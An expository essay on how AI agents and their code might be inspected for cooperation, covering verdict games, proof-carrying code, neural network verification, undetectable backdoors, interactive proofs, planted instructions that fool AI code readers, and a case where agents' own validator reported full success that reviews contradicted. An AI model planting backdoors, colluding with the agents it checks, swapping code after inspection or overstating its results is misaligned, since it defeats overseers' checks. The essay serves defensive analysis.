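The inspector's condition is about what each program would do on a yes, which has one answer for every program. If the inspector instead had to announce whether both programs *will* cooperate, there might not be exactly one correct verdict, because the programs act on what it announces. Two honest programs would cooperate on a yes and defect on a no, so either verdict would be correct. If both programs defect on a yes and cooperate on a no, neither verdict would be correct.

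### When the inspector makes mistakes

Suppose the inspector wrongly announces no to two honest programs with probability *a*, the rate of false rejection. Each company gets 1 instead of 4 after a wrong no, so its expected payoff from honesty is 4 − 3*a*. Suppose also that the inspector wrongly announces yes with probability *b*, the rate of false acceptance, when Birch submits a cheating program. Birch's best cheating program defects whatever the verdict. Birch then gets 6 after a wrong yes and 1 after a no, so its expected payoff from cheating is 1 + 5*b*.

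Honesty is an equilibrium as long as 4 − 3*a* is at least 1 + 5*b*, or

3*a* + 5*b* ≤ 3.

If the inspector never rejects honest programs, it can pass up to 60% of cheating ones and still support cooperation. If it rejects honest pairs a fifth of the time, the limit falls to 48%. These limits are surprisingly loose, but they depend on how much a successful cheat can win. If defecting against a cooperator paid 60 instead of 6, cheating would pay 1 + 59*b* on average, where *b* is the share of cheating programs that pass. With no false rejections, *b* could then be at most 3/59, or about 5%.

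The bound can also be written as *b*/(1 − *a*) ≤ 3/5. The left side is the rate at which cheats get a yes divided by the rate at which honest pairs do. If an inspector ignores the code and announces yes at random, the two rates are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the inspector can't support cooperation, however often it says yes.

The relevant *b* is the rate for the program most likely to fool the inspector, since a cheat will choose that one. An inspector that catches 99 out of 100 ordinary cheating programs has a *b* close to 1 if Birch can find the hundredth. False rejections also add up, because a joint verdict fails if the inspector wrongly rejects either program. If it wrongly rejects each one independently with probability 5%, *a* is nearly 10%.

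The victim's loss doesn't appear in the bound because each company assumes that the other is honest. The loss matters a great deal once Alder doubts Birch's honesty. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 10%. With the original payoffs, Alder should submit the honest program unless it puts the chance that Birch is cheating above about 96%. If being betrayed would leave Alder with −100 instead of 0, that threshold falls to about 20%.

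A signal can also be inaccurate by degrees rather than simply right or wrong. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give an example in which each party gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each party submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the measured difference between the two thresholds is no higher than its own. The measurement includes a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one party lowers its threshold by a small amount *d*, its program defects with probability 2*d*, because its threshold has fallen by *d* and the measured difference has risen by *d*. The party gains 2*d* on average from these defections, but it loses 3*d* because its rival now defects with probability *d*, so lowering the threshold leaves it worse off.

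Learning agents may not find such an equilibrium even when it exists. When Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained randomly initialised networks to respond to each other, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

### How much a program must learn about its rival

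Duclaux and colleagues use a transparency map as a general way to describe the information each program receives about the other. The map takes the program Birch submitted and returns the information Alder's program will receive about it, as probabilities over all the programs Birch might have submitted. Under full transparency, the actual program gets probability 1. If the map returns the same probabilities whichever program Birch submits, Alder's program receives no information about it.

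These maps fit an inspector that issues a separate verdict on each program. After a yes on Birch's program, Alder's program gives positive probability only to programs that meet the condition, and after a no, only to programs that violate it. A joint verdict doesn't quite fit, because what Alder's program learns also depends on Alder's own submission. If Alder's program meets the condition, the joint verdict gives the same information as a separate verdict on Birch's. If it doesn't, the verdict is always no and gives no information about Birch's program.

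Duclaux and colleagues say that Birch has undetectable deviations if it can always change its move without changing the information Alder's program receives. More exactly, for any program Birch might submit, any information that program might receive, and any move Birch might want, some other program must make that move while giving Alder's program the same information. If both parties have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game (those in which neither party randomises over programs) lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

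In any pure equilibrium, Birch could replace its program with a lookalike that makes the best reply to Alder's move. Alder's program would receive the same information as before, so it would make the same move. Birch cannot gain from switching in equilibrium, so its original program must already make a best reply. The same is true of Alder, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The argument also works for a joint verdict if "looks the same" means that the substitute leaves the joint verdict unchanged.

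A verdict on the right condition blocks these substitutions. Millions of different programs might earn Birch a yes, and Alder can't tell them apart, but they all cooperate when the verdict is yes, so Birch can't substitute one that defects. Suppose the inspector instead certified that both programs were free of known viruses. That verdict is also one bit and may be useful, but it would not support cooperation, because Birch could easily write a virus-free program that defects on a yes.

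In the one-party version of the theorem, both companies defect in any pure equilibrium even if only Birch has undetectable deviations. Birch's move must be a best reply to Alder's, so Birch defects. Alder then defects too, because cooperating would get it 0 and it can secure 1 by always defecting.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot. Programs scored 2 each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and its opponent scored −1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes, from 0 to 1. Each program also had a caution level, which was how probable it had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with before it cooperated. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs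 became more common.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution level of 0.8 and maps based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for maps based on behaviour and 0.07 for maps based on similarity of source code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

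These thresholds depend on a small, hand-picked collection of programs, and some of the pairings also depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. When Duclaux and colleagues made the opposite assumption about that problem, cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. They also see the result as a warning, because they are mainly concerned that AI agents meant to check each other might collude.

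For an inspector, the amount of information matters less than these figures suggest. If all eight programs are equally likely, identifying one takes three bits, and a yes-or-no verdict supplies at most one. Yet a verdict on the right condition can satisfy even a program that requires certainty, because every program that could have received a yes will cooperate. The maps in the experiments instead grouped programs by overall similarity, which can put a cheat in the same group as a cooperator.

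### When the inspected code is not the code that runs

The main objection to the verdict game is that the inspector reads a file, while Alder has to deal with whatever Birch runs that night. If Birch can submit one program and run another, it chooses both, and the verdict depends only on the file it submits. Birch can submit the honest program, get a yes, and run a program that makes any move it likes. Such switches are undetectable deviations, so by the one-party version of the theorem the only pure equilibrium is mutual defection, even though the inspector reads the file perfectly.

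Economists encountered this problem when studying hired agents. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that hiring an agent can't really change the equilibrium if the other side can't observe the agent's instructions. They also cite a later paper by Fershtman and Kalai, which argued that even unobserved delegation may matter a great deal under a stricter definition of equilibrium. So the pessimistic conclusion depends partly on how equilibrium is defined, but a company with valuable data would be unwise to rely on the more optimistic result.

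Suppose Birch tries to replace its program after the inspection and succeeds with probability *s*. If a failed attempt just leaves the honest program in place, Birch gets 6 when it succeeds and the honest payoff of 4 when it fails, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If a failed attempt instead changes the verdict to a no before the exchange, Birch expects 1 + 5*s* and does better by staying honest as long as *s* is below 0.6. Safeguards must therefore report tampering as well as prevent it. Detecting a swap after the exchange helps only if someone can penalize Birch. A penalty *F*, collected with probability *d*, deters a swap that always succeeds if *dF* is at least 2.

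Tennenholtz's model has no such gap, because the same computer reads the programs and runs them. Alder and Birch could do the same by running both agents on a machine the inspector controls, but they would then give up some of the control that made an inspector more attractive than an acting mediator. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which program it is running, might let them keep the agents on their own machines.

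People discussing online how AI systems could verify each other have also suggested running the disclosed code in a sandbox, predicting what it will do, and comparing the predictions with the real system's behaviour over time. The inspector could do this without showing Alder the code. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that a party tested only on certain inputs can change its behaviour on all the others without being noticed. For example, Birch could behave perfectly for a year, then pad its list on the night when Alder's list is most valuable.

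A company may also have good reasons to change its code after an inspection. Fraudsters change their methods, and Birch can't freeze its agent for a year to preserve a verdict. The simplest solution is for each verdict to cover one exact version and expire with the next update. The inspector would then have to check every new version before the following exchange, which could mean an inspection every night. The watchdog from the same online discussions takes this idea further by having live access to both programs, but it would also hold the secrets the whole time.

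Kalai and colleagues raise the possibility of partial commitments, which rule out some moves and leave the rest to the parties. Birch could put the code that responds to the verdict into a small module and fix only that module, while it kept updating its rules for spotting fraud. This would require far fewer inspections. It would also leave a loophole if the module sends whatever list it receives, because an update elsewhere could fill the list with stale accounts before it reaches the module.

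Birch might run exactly the code that the inspector approved, but with a hidden second program beside it. The approved agent would produce a full list, and the second program would replace it with a padded one before the other party receives it.

One contributor to the online discussions proposed using up the rival's spare computing power. If the approved program needs only part of Birch's computing power, Birch must spend the rest on puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check, leaving nothing to run a second program on. This works only if the inspector knows how much computing power Birch has, and other participants quickly found ways around it. Birch could understate its capacity or find a faster way to solve the puzzles. Standard hardware for both sides would make these tricks harder, but Birch could still rent a machine elsewhere. A company would also be vulnerable while its computers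 were busy with puzzles, and the contributor could imagine using the scheme only for short periods or between parties of very unequal power.

Controlling which program can make the move may be easier. Alder doesn't need to know everything that runs on Birch's computers if it accepts only lists signed with a key that the approved program alone holds. A second program could still run, but Alder would reject its lists. Birch would then have to prove that nobody, including its own engineers, had copied the key.

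## What an inspector can establish by reading code

An inspector is sound if it never falsely accepts, and complete if it never falsely rejects. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an inspector that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For almost any condition about behaviour, no inspector can be both sound and complete for every possible program. The parties can do much to reduce this problem through their choice of which programs to submit.

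### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, and an inspector can easily check, for example, whether Birch's file is identical to an approved one.

The verdict game shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an inspector always reaches a finding on whether a program would send its full list after a yes, and is never wrong. Birch could then write a program that, on receiving a yes, runs a copy of the inspector on the program's own text. The program sends padding if the copy finds that it would send the full list, and sends the full list if the copy finds that it wouldn't. The copy is wrong in both cases, so no such inspector can exist. Keeping the inspector's code secret from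 Birch doesn't change this, because the program exists whether or not Birch knows how to write it.

The inspector could instead run the program and watch. If the program sends its full list, the inspector will eventually see this and can announce yes. But if the program is still running after a week and hasn't sent the full list, the inspector can't tell whether it ever will.

A time limit removes this difficulty. If the condition requires a response within a minute and the inspector takes an hour, Birch's program has no time to run the inspector and contradict it. The inspector can in principle test every case, because every run ends within a minute, but there may still be too many cases to test. A program that reads only the verdict has two cases, while one that also reads a yes-or-no flag for each of a million accounts has 2 to the power of 1,000,001.

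The parties can also agree to write their programs in a restricted language. If a program can jump forwards but never backwards, it can't loop, so it must finish. The programming language Rust applies the same idea to memory. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that it can't show to be safe, including some code that is safe. This gives up completeness to keep soundness, and programmers accept it because they can usually rewrite the rejected code.

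### Proofs that the party supplies

Rice's theorem concerns an inspector that has to work out the answer unaided. Birch wrote its program and presumably knows why it works, so Birch can be asked to prove it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this idea under the name proof-carrying code. They wanted the kernel of an operating system, the part with unrestricted access to the machine, to run small programs from users it had no reason to trust. The method has five steps:

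1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, which includes a fixed procedure for turning any program into a logical statement. If the statement is provable, the program is safe.
2. The user writes a program, applies the procedure and finds a proof of the resulting statement.
3. The user sends the kernel the program and the proof together.
4. The kernel applies the procedure to the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.
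5. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a tag and a number for each user. A user's program may read both, but may change the number only if the tag is not zero. The program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the number if the tag is not zero. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction and adds a requirement wherever the program touches memory. Here it requires that both locations be readable and that the number's location be writable if the tag is not zero. The user proves that these requirements follow from what the kernel guarantees at the start. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

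If someone alters the program on its way to the kernel, the procedure produces a different statement, which the old proof usually won't prove. If it does, the altered program is safe too. The kernel's check therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the program or who has handled it since.

Necula and Lee also tried the method on four packet filters, programs of 8 to 47 instructions that select network traffic. Their theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help from the programmer. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Loops make the proofs harder. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* requires the programmer to supply an invariant for each loop, a statement that remains true on every pass. In a program that adds up a list, for example, the invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer.

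Alder and Birch could use the same method with their condition in place of the safety policy. Each would prove that its program responds to the verdict as agreed, and the inspector would only check the proofs. The inspector would reject programs that meet the condition but have no proof that anyone can find. An honest company can guard against this by writing a program whose behaviour it knows how to prove, and by running the same checker itself before it submits anything. False rejections should therefore be rare, without the inspector having to accept more cheating programs.

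### How small the inspector can be

Software that finds proofs is large and complicated, because no prover of limited size can handle every problem and developers keep adding features. A proof checker can be much smaller because it only has to confirm that each step follows from a fixed list of rules. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built the smallest useful checker they could, for programs that ran on Sparc processors. Its users had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for the Java systems of the time.

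The specification took up 1,865 of those 2,700 lines, including 1,465 that described the processor's instructions and 105 that defined safety. A mistake in the specification can lead the checker to accept a valid proof of the wrong thing, whereas a bug in the prover can only stop it from finding a valid proof.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, shows that code proven to meet its specification can still have defects the specification doesn't rule out. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of proof checkers, and a human reviewed only the specifications. One checker's specification required soundness, meaning that whenever the checker accepted a proof, the claim was true. Philipp points out that a checker could satisfy this requirement and still reject good proofs on a secret signal or copy its input to a second output. An inspector proven sound could likewise fail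 Alder on a secret signal or send Alder's code to Birch.

Small checkers can have ordinary bugs too. Philipp found faults in three existing ones. One checker treated numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8 and accepted a proof that a consistent formula was contradictory. Philipp responded by verifying the checkers themselves and, for most kinds of proof, building two separately written ones.

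### Writing the condition down

Before anyone can prove a condition, someone has to state it formally. The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes three common kinds of specification. Functional correctness specifies exactly what a program computes, and usually takes the most work. Isolation requires only that a program doesn't interfere with other parts of a system, for instance by reading memory without permission. Side-channel security requires that secrets don't leak through, for example, the time a computation takes.

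The agreement between Alder and Birch needs functional correctness, and "full" is the hard word to define. They might define a full list as every account in the sender's database that its fraud rules scored above 0.8 in the last 30 days. Birch could then prove that its program sends all of these accounts after a yes. The proof would remain valid even if Birch connected the program to an old copy of the database, because reading code can establish what a program does with its data but not whether the data are true.

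Proofs can also cover individual actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program called the Airlock that stands between an agent and its tools. With every action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, because that is false, so the booking doesn't go through.

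Nobody has to inspect the agent, so it could be a neural network that no one understands. For terms that are hard to define formally, such as whether a hotel is good, the parties appoint an expert in advance and treat the expert's judgement as the truth. The expert may be a particular AI model with a particular prompt. The Airlock needs more control than an inspector does, because it can block the agent's actions and must be the agent's only route to the outside world. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far developed the system only for one agent under one contract.

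### Verifying neural networks

Many of the agents that companies would want to inspect contain neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. The number of cases is again the obstacle to verifying them. In a common design, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Rice's theorem does not rule out verification, because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops.

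Verification tools avoid going through the combinations one by one. One might check, for example, whether an image classifier gives the same label to every picture that differs only slightly from a given photograph. A typical tool calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's possible outputs for all those pictures. If the final limits leave only one possible label, that proves the classifier labels them all the same way. If the limits are too loose to prove this, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

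*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on a contest between tools that verify neural networks. The contest had 25 sets of problems, and each tool ran on a single rented machine for up to six hours per set. The smaller networks included the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have 300 hidden units each. The contest also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

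A tool entered for a problem set may not have solved every problem in it, and one team's method for larger networks gave only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. A large language model may have thousands of times more weights than VGG-16. The condition would also have to hold for any text the model might read, a much wider claim than one about slight changes to a photograph.

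### Backdoors that nobody can find

A tool that runs out of time might succeed on a faster machine. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some networks can contain backdoors that no realistic amount of computing could detect. A backdoor lets whoever planted it change a network's output by making a slight, secret change to the input.

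The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The builder adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes the output if it finds one. Someone who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature to trigger the component. But an inspector that reads the classifier's code might notice it.

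The second construction defeats that inspector too. It applies to a simple training method that picks a large number of random features and then fits weights to them. A dishonest trainer follows this method but draws the random numbers from a subtly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Even an inspector with all the weights and the training data could not tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

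Any efficient inspector of such networks must say yes to backdoored ones almost as often as to honest ones, so the two parties can't rely on its verdict to cooperate.

The second result covers shallow networks trained in a particular way, not language models, and it rules out only detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to neutralise some backdoors without finding them. If the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear one, a user can query the network at random points related to the real input and work out the answer from the replies. The network never receives the original input, so a trigger hidden there has no effect. Fraud probably doesn't follow a pattern that simple.

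Alder and Birch could also deal with the problem during training. The second construction works only if the trainer controls the random numbers, so Birch could train its network with numbers that both companies helped generate, and the inspector could repeat the training to confirm the result. The inspector would then check how Birch made the network, which may be possible even when no one can prove anything useful about the finished network. Birch could still choose misleading training data.

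### Asking the party questions

An inspector can also ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that may be lying, then accepts or rejects its claim. The proof system is valid if the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 1 − *ε*₁ and rejects false ones with probability at least 1 − *ε*₂ whatever the prover does, with *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ < 1. Questioning lets a verifier settle many problems it could not solve alone.

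In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained neural networks as both prover and verifier. In their main protocol, the two exchange messages until the verifier decides. The verifier's objective is to be right even in its worst case, while the prover's is to win acceptance whether or not the claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, where a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the game's approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

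One study tested whether GPT-4o-mini, acting as verifier, could tell if a program met its specification after questioning GPT-4o, a stronger model. The researchers took pairs of human-written solutions to Python programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of each pair. The median change was seven characters. They trained both models over eight rounds, using conversations in which the verifier had reached the right answer.

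Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, around 11%, came from questioning a single prover and from questioning two provers that couldn't confer. But a later change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline. Both models are also old now. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

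Birch's own model could act as the prover and answer the inspector's questions about Birch's program. Using two provers would be harder, because if both belonged to Birch, the inspector would have to make sure they couldn't communicate. In a debate, where one prover defends the program and the other attacks it, Alder would naturally supply the attacker, but Alder's model would then have to read Birch's code.

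### AI models as code readers

The simplest AI inspector reads the program and gives its opinion. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test was usually right, but the strategies it read were short and none had been written to fool it.

Philipp's project provides more recent evidence, since most of its agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5. Agents wrote a formal description of one stage of a verification tool, and other agents reviewed it. The description failed four of its six reviews, even though the agents' own validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, an agent built an example that made the system certify a false claim. In a review elsewhere in the project, 18 faults were planted in a program that reads input files. The agents' original tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led to false proofs.

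The project also found real faults in five widely used solvers, programs that answer logical questions automatically. Within days, the maintainers of one solver had fixed both faults that Philipp reported to them. Much of this came from comparing the answers of different programs, so it doesn't test reading alone, and a single project can't establish an error rate. Still, the agents were much better at finding a specific fault than at judging that none remained. Anyone can check a counterexample, but there is no similar way to check a model's claim that it found nothing. A second model's opinion may not add much because, as Philipp notes, models from the same family can share blind spots.

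A model that reads a program also reads its comments, variable names and error messages, any of which could contain text addressed to the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against planted instructions and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke through most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero.

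Before the model sees the code, the inspector can delete comments and rename variables without changing what the program does. But it has to keep any text the program needs, and that text could be planted to fool the model. It is safer to have the model look for a proof and to require that a small checker, which doesn't process English, accept it. Planted text can then at worst cause a false rejection, whereas it can cause a false acceptance if the inspector announces yes whenever the model finds no fault.

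### What Alder and Birch could check, and when to say "undecided"

Alder and Birch could already get a sound verdict on much of their agreement if they designed their agents to be inspected. Each would use a restricted language to write a single module that assembles the list and responds to the verdict. Each would then prove that its module sends every account that its fraud model scores above the agreed level if the verdict is yes, and sends padding if it is no. The fraud model could be a neural network of any size, because the proof takes its scores as given.

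The inspector couldn't establish that the scores were honest, that the fraud model had no backdoor, or that the database was up to date. An AI reader might find evidence of cheating in any of the three, but if it found none, Alder would learn much less than it would from a proof.

Sometimes the inspector won't know the answer. A proof may have a gap, a verification tool may run out of time, or an AI reader may suspect a problem but have no example to show. If the only verdicts are yes and no, a sound inspector has to announce no in these cases, and Alder may take this as evidence that Birch tried to cheat. Philipp's checkers instead report "not certified", which leaves the question open. The network verification contest also accepts "unknown" as an answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, so a team can expect to gain from answering only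 if it is more than 93.75% sure.

An inspector could also report "undecided", but the parties' programs would have to treat that as a no, or Birch could gain by submitting code too complicated for anyone to judge. The advantage of "undecided" over a no is that Birch can simplify its code and try again without having been accused of anything. Birch could also complicate its code on purpose and claim it was unintentional, so Alder would be wise to limit how many times it accepts that excuse.

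## What a verdict gives away, and what secrecy gains

Alder and Birch never see each other's code, but they learn something about it from every verdict. How much they learn depends on which verdict they expected.

### How much one verdict tells

Information theorists measure the information in a message by how unlikely the message was. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one. If the two companies were 90% sure of a yes, a yes carries about 0.15 bits and a no carries about 3.3, slightly more than the result of a random choice among eight options. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit on average, and reaches that maximum only when yes and no are equally likely.

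A yes also reveals little that Alder wouldn't have found out that night anyway, when Birch's full list arrived. A no can be much more revealing, especially to someone who already knows half the answer. Take an outsider who thinks each program has an independent 95% chance of meeting the condition, which makes a joint yes about 90% likely. After a no from an inspector that makes no mistakes, the outsider puts the chance that Birch's program failed at 51%, and the chance that Alder's failed at 51% too. But if Alder knows that its own program passes, it knows for certain that Birch's failed. A joint verdict therefore hides the culprit from everyone except the company with the most interest in knowing. (If Alder's own program fails, the verdict is always no, and Alder learns nothing about Birch's.)

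The inspector could make a no less revealing about Birch by announcing no at random to one honest pair in ten. After a no, Alder would then put the chance that Birch's program had failed at only 34%. Each honest company would lose an average of 0.3 per night as a result. Honesty would still be an equilibrium in the verdict game if the inspector passed up to 54% of cheating programs.

The number of bits doesn't indicate how much harm a disclosure will do. For example, whether a seller would accept half its asking price is a single bit, but a buyer would pay a lot to know it.

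### Conditions that work as probes

Birch wants to sell Alder an archive of old fraud cases. The code of Birch's selling agent contains the lowest price the agent will accept, $420,000. The archive is worth $800,000 to Alder. Alder proposes that the inspector check whether Birch's agent would accept $500,000, so that nobody wastes time on a hopeless negotiation. If the inspector reports yes, Alder has no reason to offer more than $500,000, and Birch has lost its chance of getting a higher price, such as $700,000. Ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, would identify one price among 1,024.

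Because the parties must agree on the condition beforehand, Birch can reject this question, and Alder can't refine it after seeing the verdict. This protects Birch only if it understands what the condition would reveal. The probe would be easy to spot in a one-sentence condition but much harder to find in forty pages of formal specification.

A fairer condition is that the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's minimum. Both companies then learn from a yes that a deal is possible. But Alder can still probe for Birch's minimum by submitting an agent with a false limit. If it enters $500,000, Alder learns from a yes that Birch's minimum is $500,000 or less, which Birch refused to reveal before. If the inspected agent also does the bargaining, Alder risks losing a purchase it wanted, because an agent with a limit of $500,000 can't buy if Birch's minimum is $600,000.

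That cost may not be enough to keep Alder honest. Suppose that after a yes, the price is halfway between the two stated limits. Suppose also that Birch states its minimum honestly, and Alder thinks this minimum is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. Alder expects to gain $160,000 if it enters its true limit of $800,000, and about $213,000 if it enters $533,000. It therefore does better by understating, but the sale then falls through whenever Birch's minimum is between $533,000 and $800,000, even though both companies would have gained from it. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that private information often makes this kind of waste unavoidable in bargaining of this type.

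### Signals outside the verdict

An inspector that announces its verdict immediately also reveals how long the check took. A no after two seconds suggests that something obvious was missing, while a no after an hour suggests a long program with a subtle fault. The inspector can avoid this by always announcing at the same time of night. Adding "undecided" as a third verdict raises the maximum average information per verdict from one bit to 1.58 bits. An "undecided" verdict also reveals to Alder that someone's code was hard to judge. If Birch withdraws when the inspector asks for one more module, Alder may guess what was in the module. The inspector can make a withdrawal look like any other failure by announcing a plain no after each one.

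Refusing inspection altogether is harder to disguise. If Birch's minimum were above $500,000, Birch would have little reason to refuse Alder's question, since a no would only encourage Alder to offer more. So if Birch refuses, Alder can infer that the minimum is probably lower. Birch would do better to adopt a policy, before it has a price to hide, of refusing all questions about price.

Game theorists call the extreme form of this inference full unravelling. Parties with good news prove it, so the others assume that anyone who stays silent has bad news, until silence hides nothing. This can make an inspector unnecessary, because the parties disclose everything relevant themselves. Unravelling often fails when proving the good news would also reveal dangerous secrets.

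### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study parties that can disclose private information conditionally. Each party has a type, which covers all its private information. A party knows its own type and how likely the others' types are. It submits a commitment device of the kind Kalai and colleagues studied, which here also determines which other parties learn its owner's type.

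The model makes strong assumptions. Each party can reveal either its exact type or nothing, and can never reveal a false type. There is no mediator, but the devices can read one another and use a trustworthy lottery to coordinate their moves.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. A set of expected payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when some joint plan produces it and every party, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. As in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the designated devices follow the plan with one another and punish a party that submits any other device. They also reveal their owners' types to each other but not to that party, because the punishment may work only if it doesn't know the others' types.

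An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covers devices that can't disclose types. Its equilibria must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain from being treated as another type. Conditional disclosure removes that requirement, because a party can't pass itself off as another type.

The main example, adapted from a model by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, concerns two countries dividing a territory worth 1. Country 1 makes an offer, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. In this illustration, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 wins with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.6 from war, while a weak one wins with probability 0.4 and expects 0.3. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below 60%, its best offer is 0.3. A weak opponent accepts, but a strong one fights, which leaves country 1 with an expected 0.2 and country 2 with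 0.6.

A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors count its army. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 doesn't attack either place while it has to guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it knew the weak point, it would offer 0.6 and attack there anyway. Country 2 would end up with less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

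With conditional disclosure, country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1's device is committed to offering a strong opponent 0.7 and not exploiting the weak point. Country 1 then gets 0.3 and country 2 gets 0.7, each 0.1 more than from war. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, a weak country 2 gets 0.4, so country 1 avoids war with strong opponents but gets a slightly worse deal against weak ones. It would avoid that loss if the countries agreed on 0.6 for a strong country 2 and 0.3 for a weak one.

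The war also depends on inspection revealing either everything or nothing. As DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would do so unconditionally, and country 1 would treat any country that refused as weak. They expect AI agents to face all-or-nothing inspection, because a neural network may have no separate part that shows one fact and hides the rest. A neutral inspector could keep the rest hidden by examining everything and announcing only "strong" or "weak".

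Conditional disclosure can still achieve some things that partial disclosure can't. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a good, the higher bid wins, and both firms pay their bids. Each firm's private valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium neither firm reveals its valuation, and a firm that values the good at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a profit of 0.32. If the firms' devices reveal the valuations to each other and commit the firm with the lower valuation to bid nothing, the other firm can win with a tiny bid. A firm that values the good at 0.8 then expects a profit of almost 0.64. This wouldn't work without verified disclosure, because the firm with the lower valuation would exaggerate it.

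The assumption that nobody can reveal a false type is easier to accept for armies than for prices. Inspectors can count tanks, but the limit in Alder's buying agent is just a number someone at Alder typed in. Conditional disclosure would save the archive sale only if something besides the code could prove what the archive was worth to Alder. DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version for programs that simulate each other. To keep the simulations from running forever, each program has a small chance of revealing its owner's type unconditionally, so a cheat occasionally learns the type without meeting the conditions for disclosure.

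### A mediator that keeps weakness secret

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) covers a less favourable case, in which nobody can prove anything. Two countries dispute a pie of size 1. Each is either strong or weak, and only that country knows which. War shrinks the pie, but a strong country fighting a weak one still expects more than half of the original. The mediator hears a confidential report from each country and then either recommends a split or quits. Either country may lie in its report, and either may reject the recommendation and fight.

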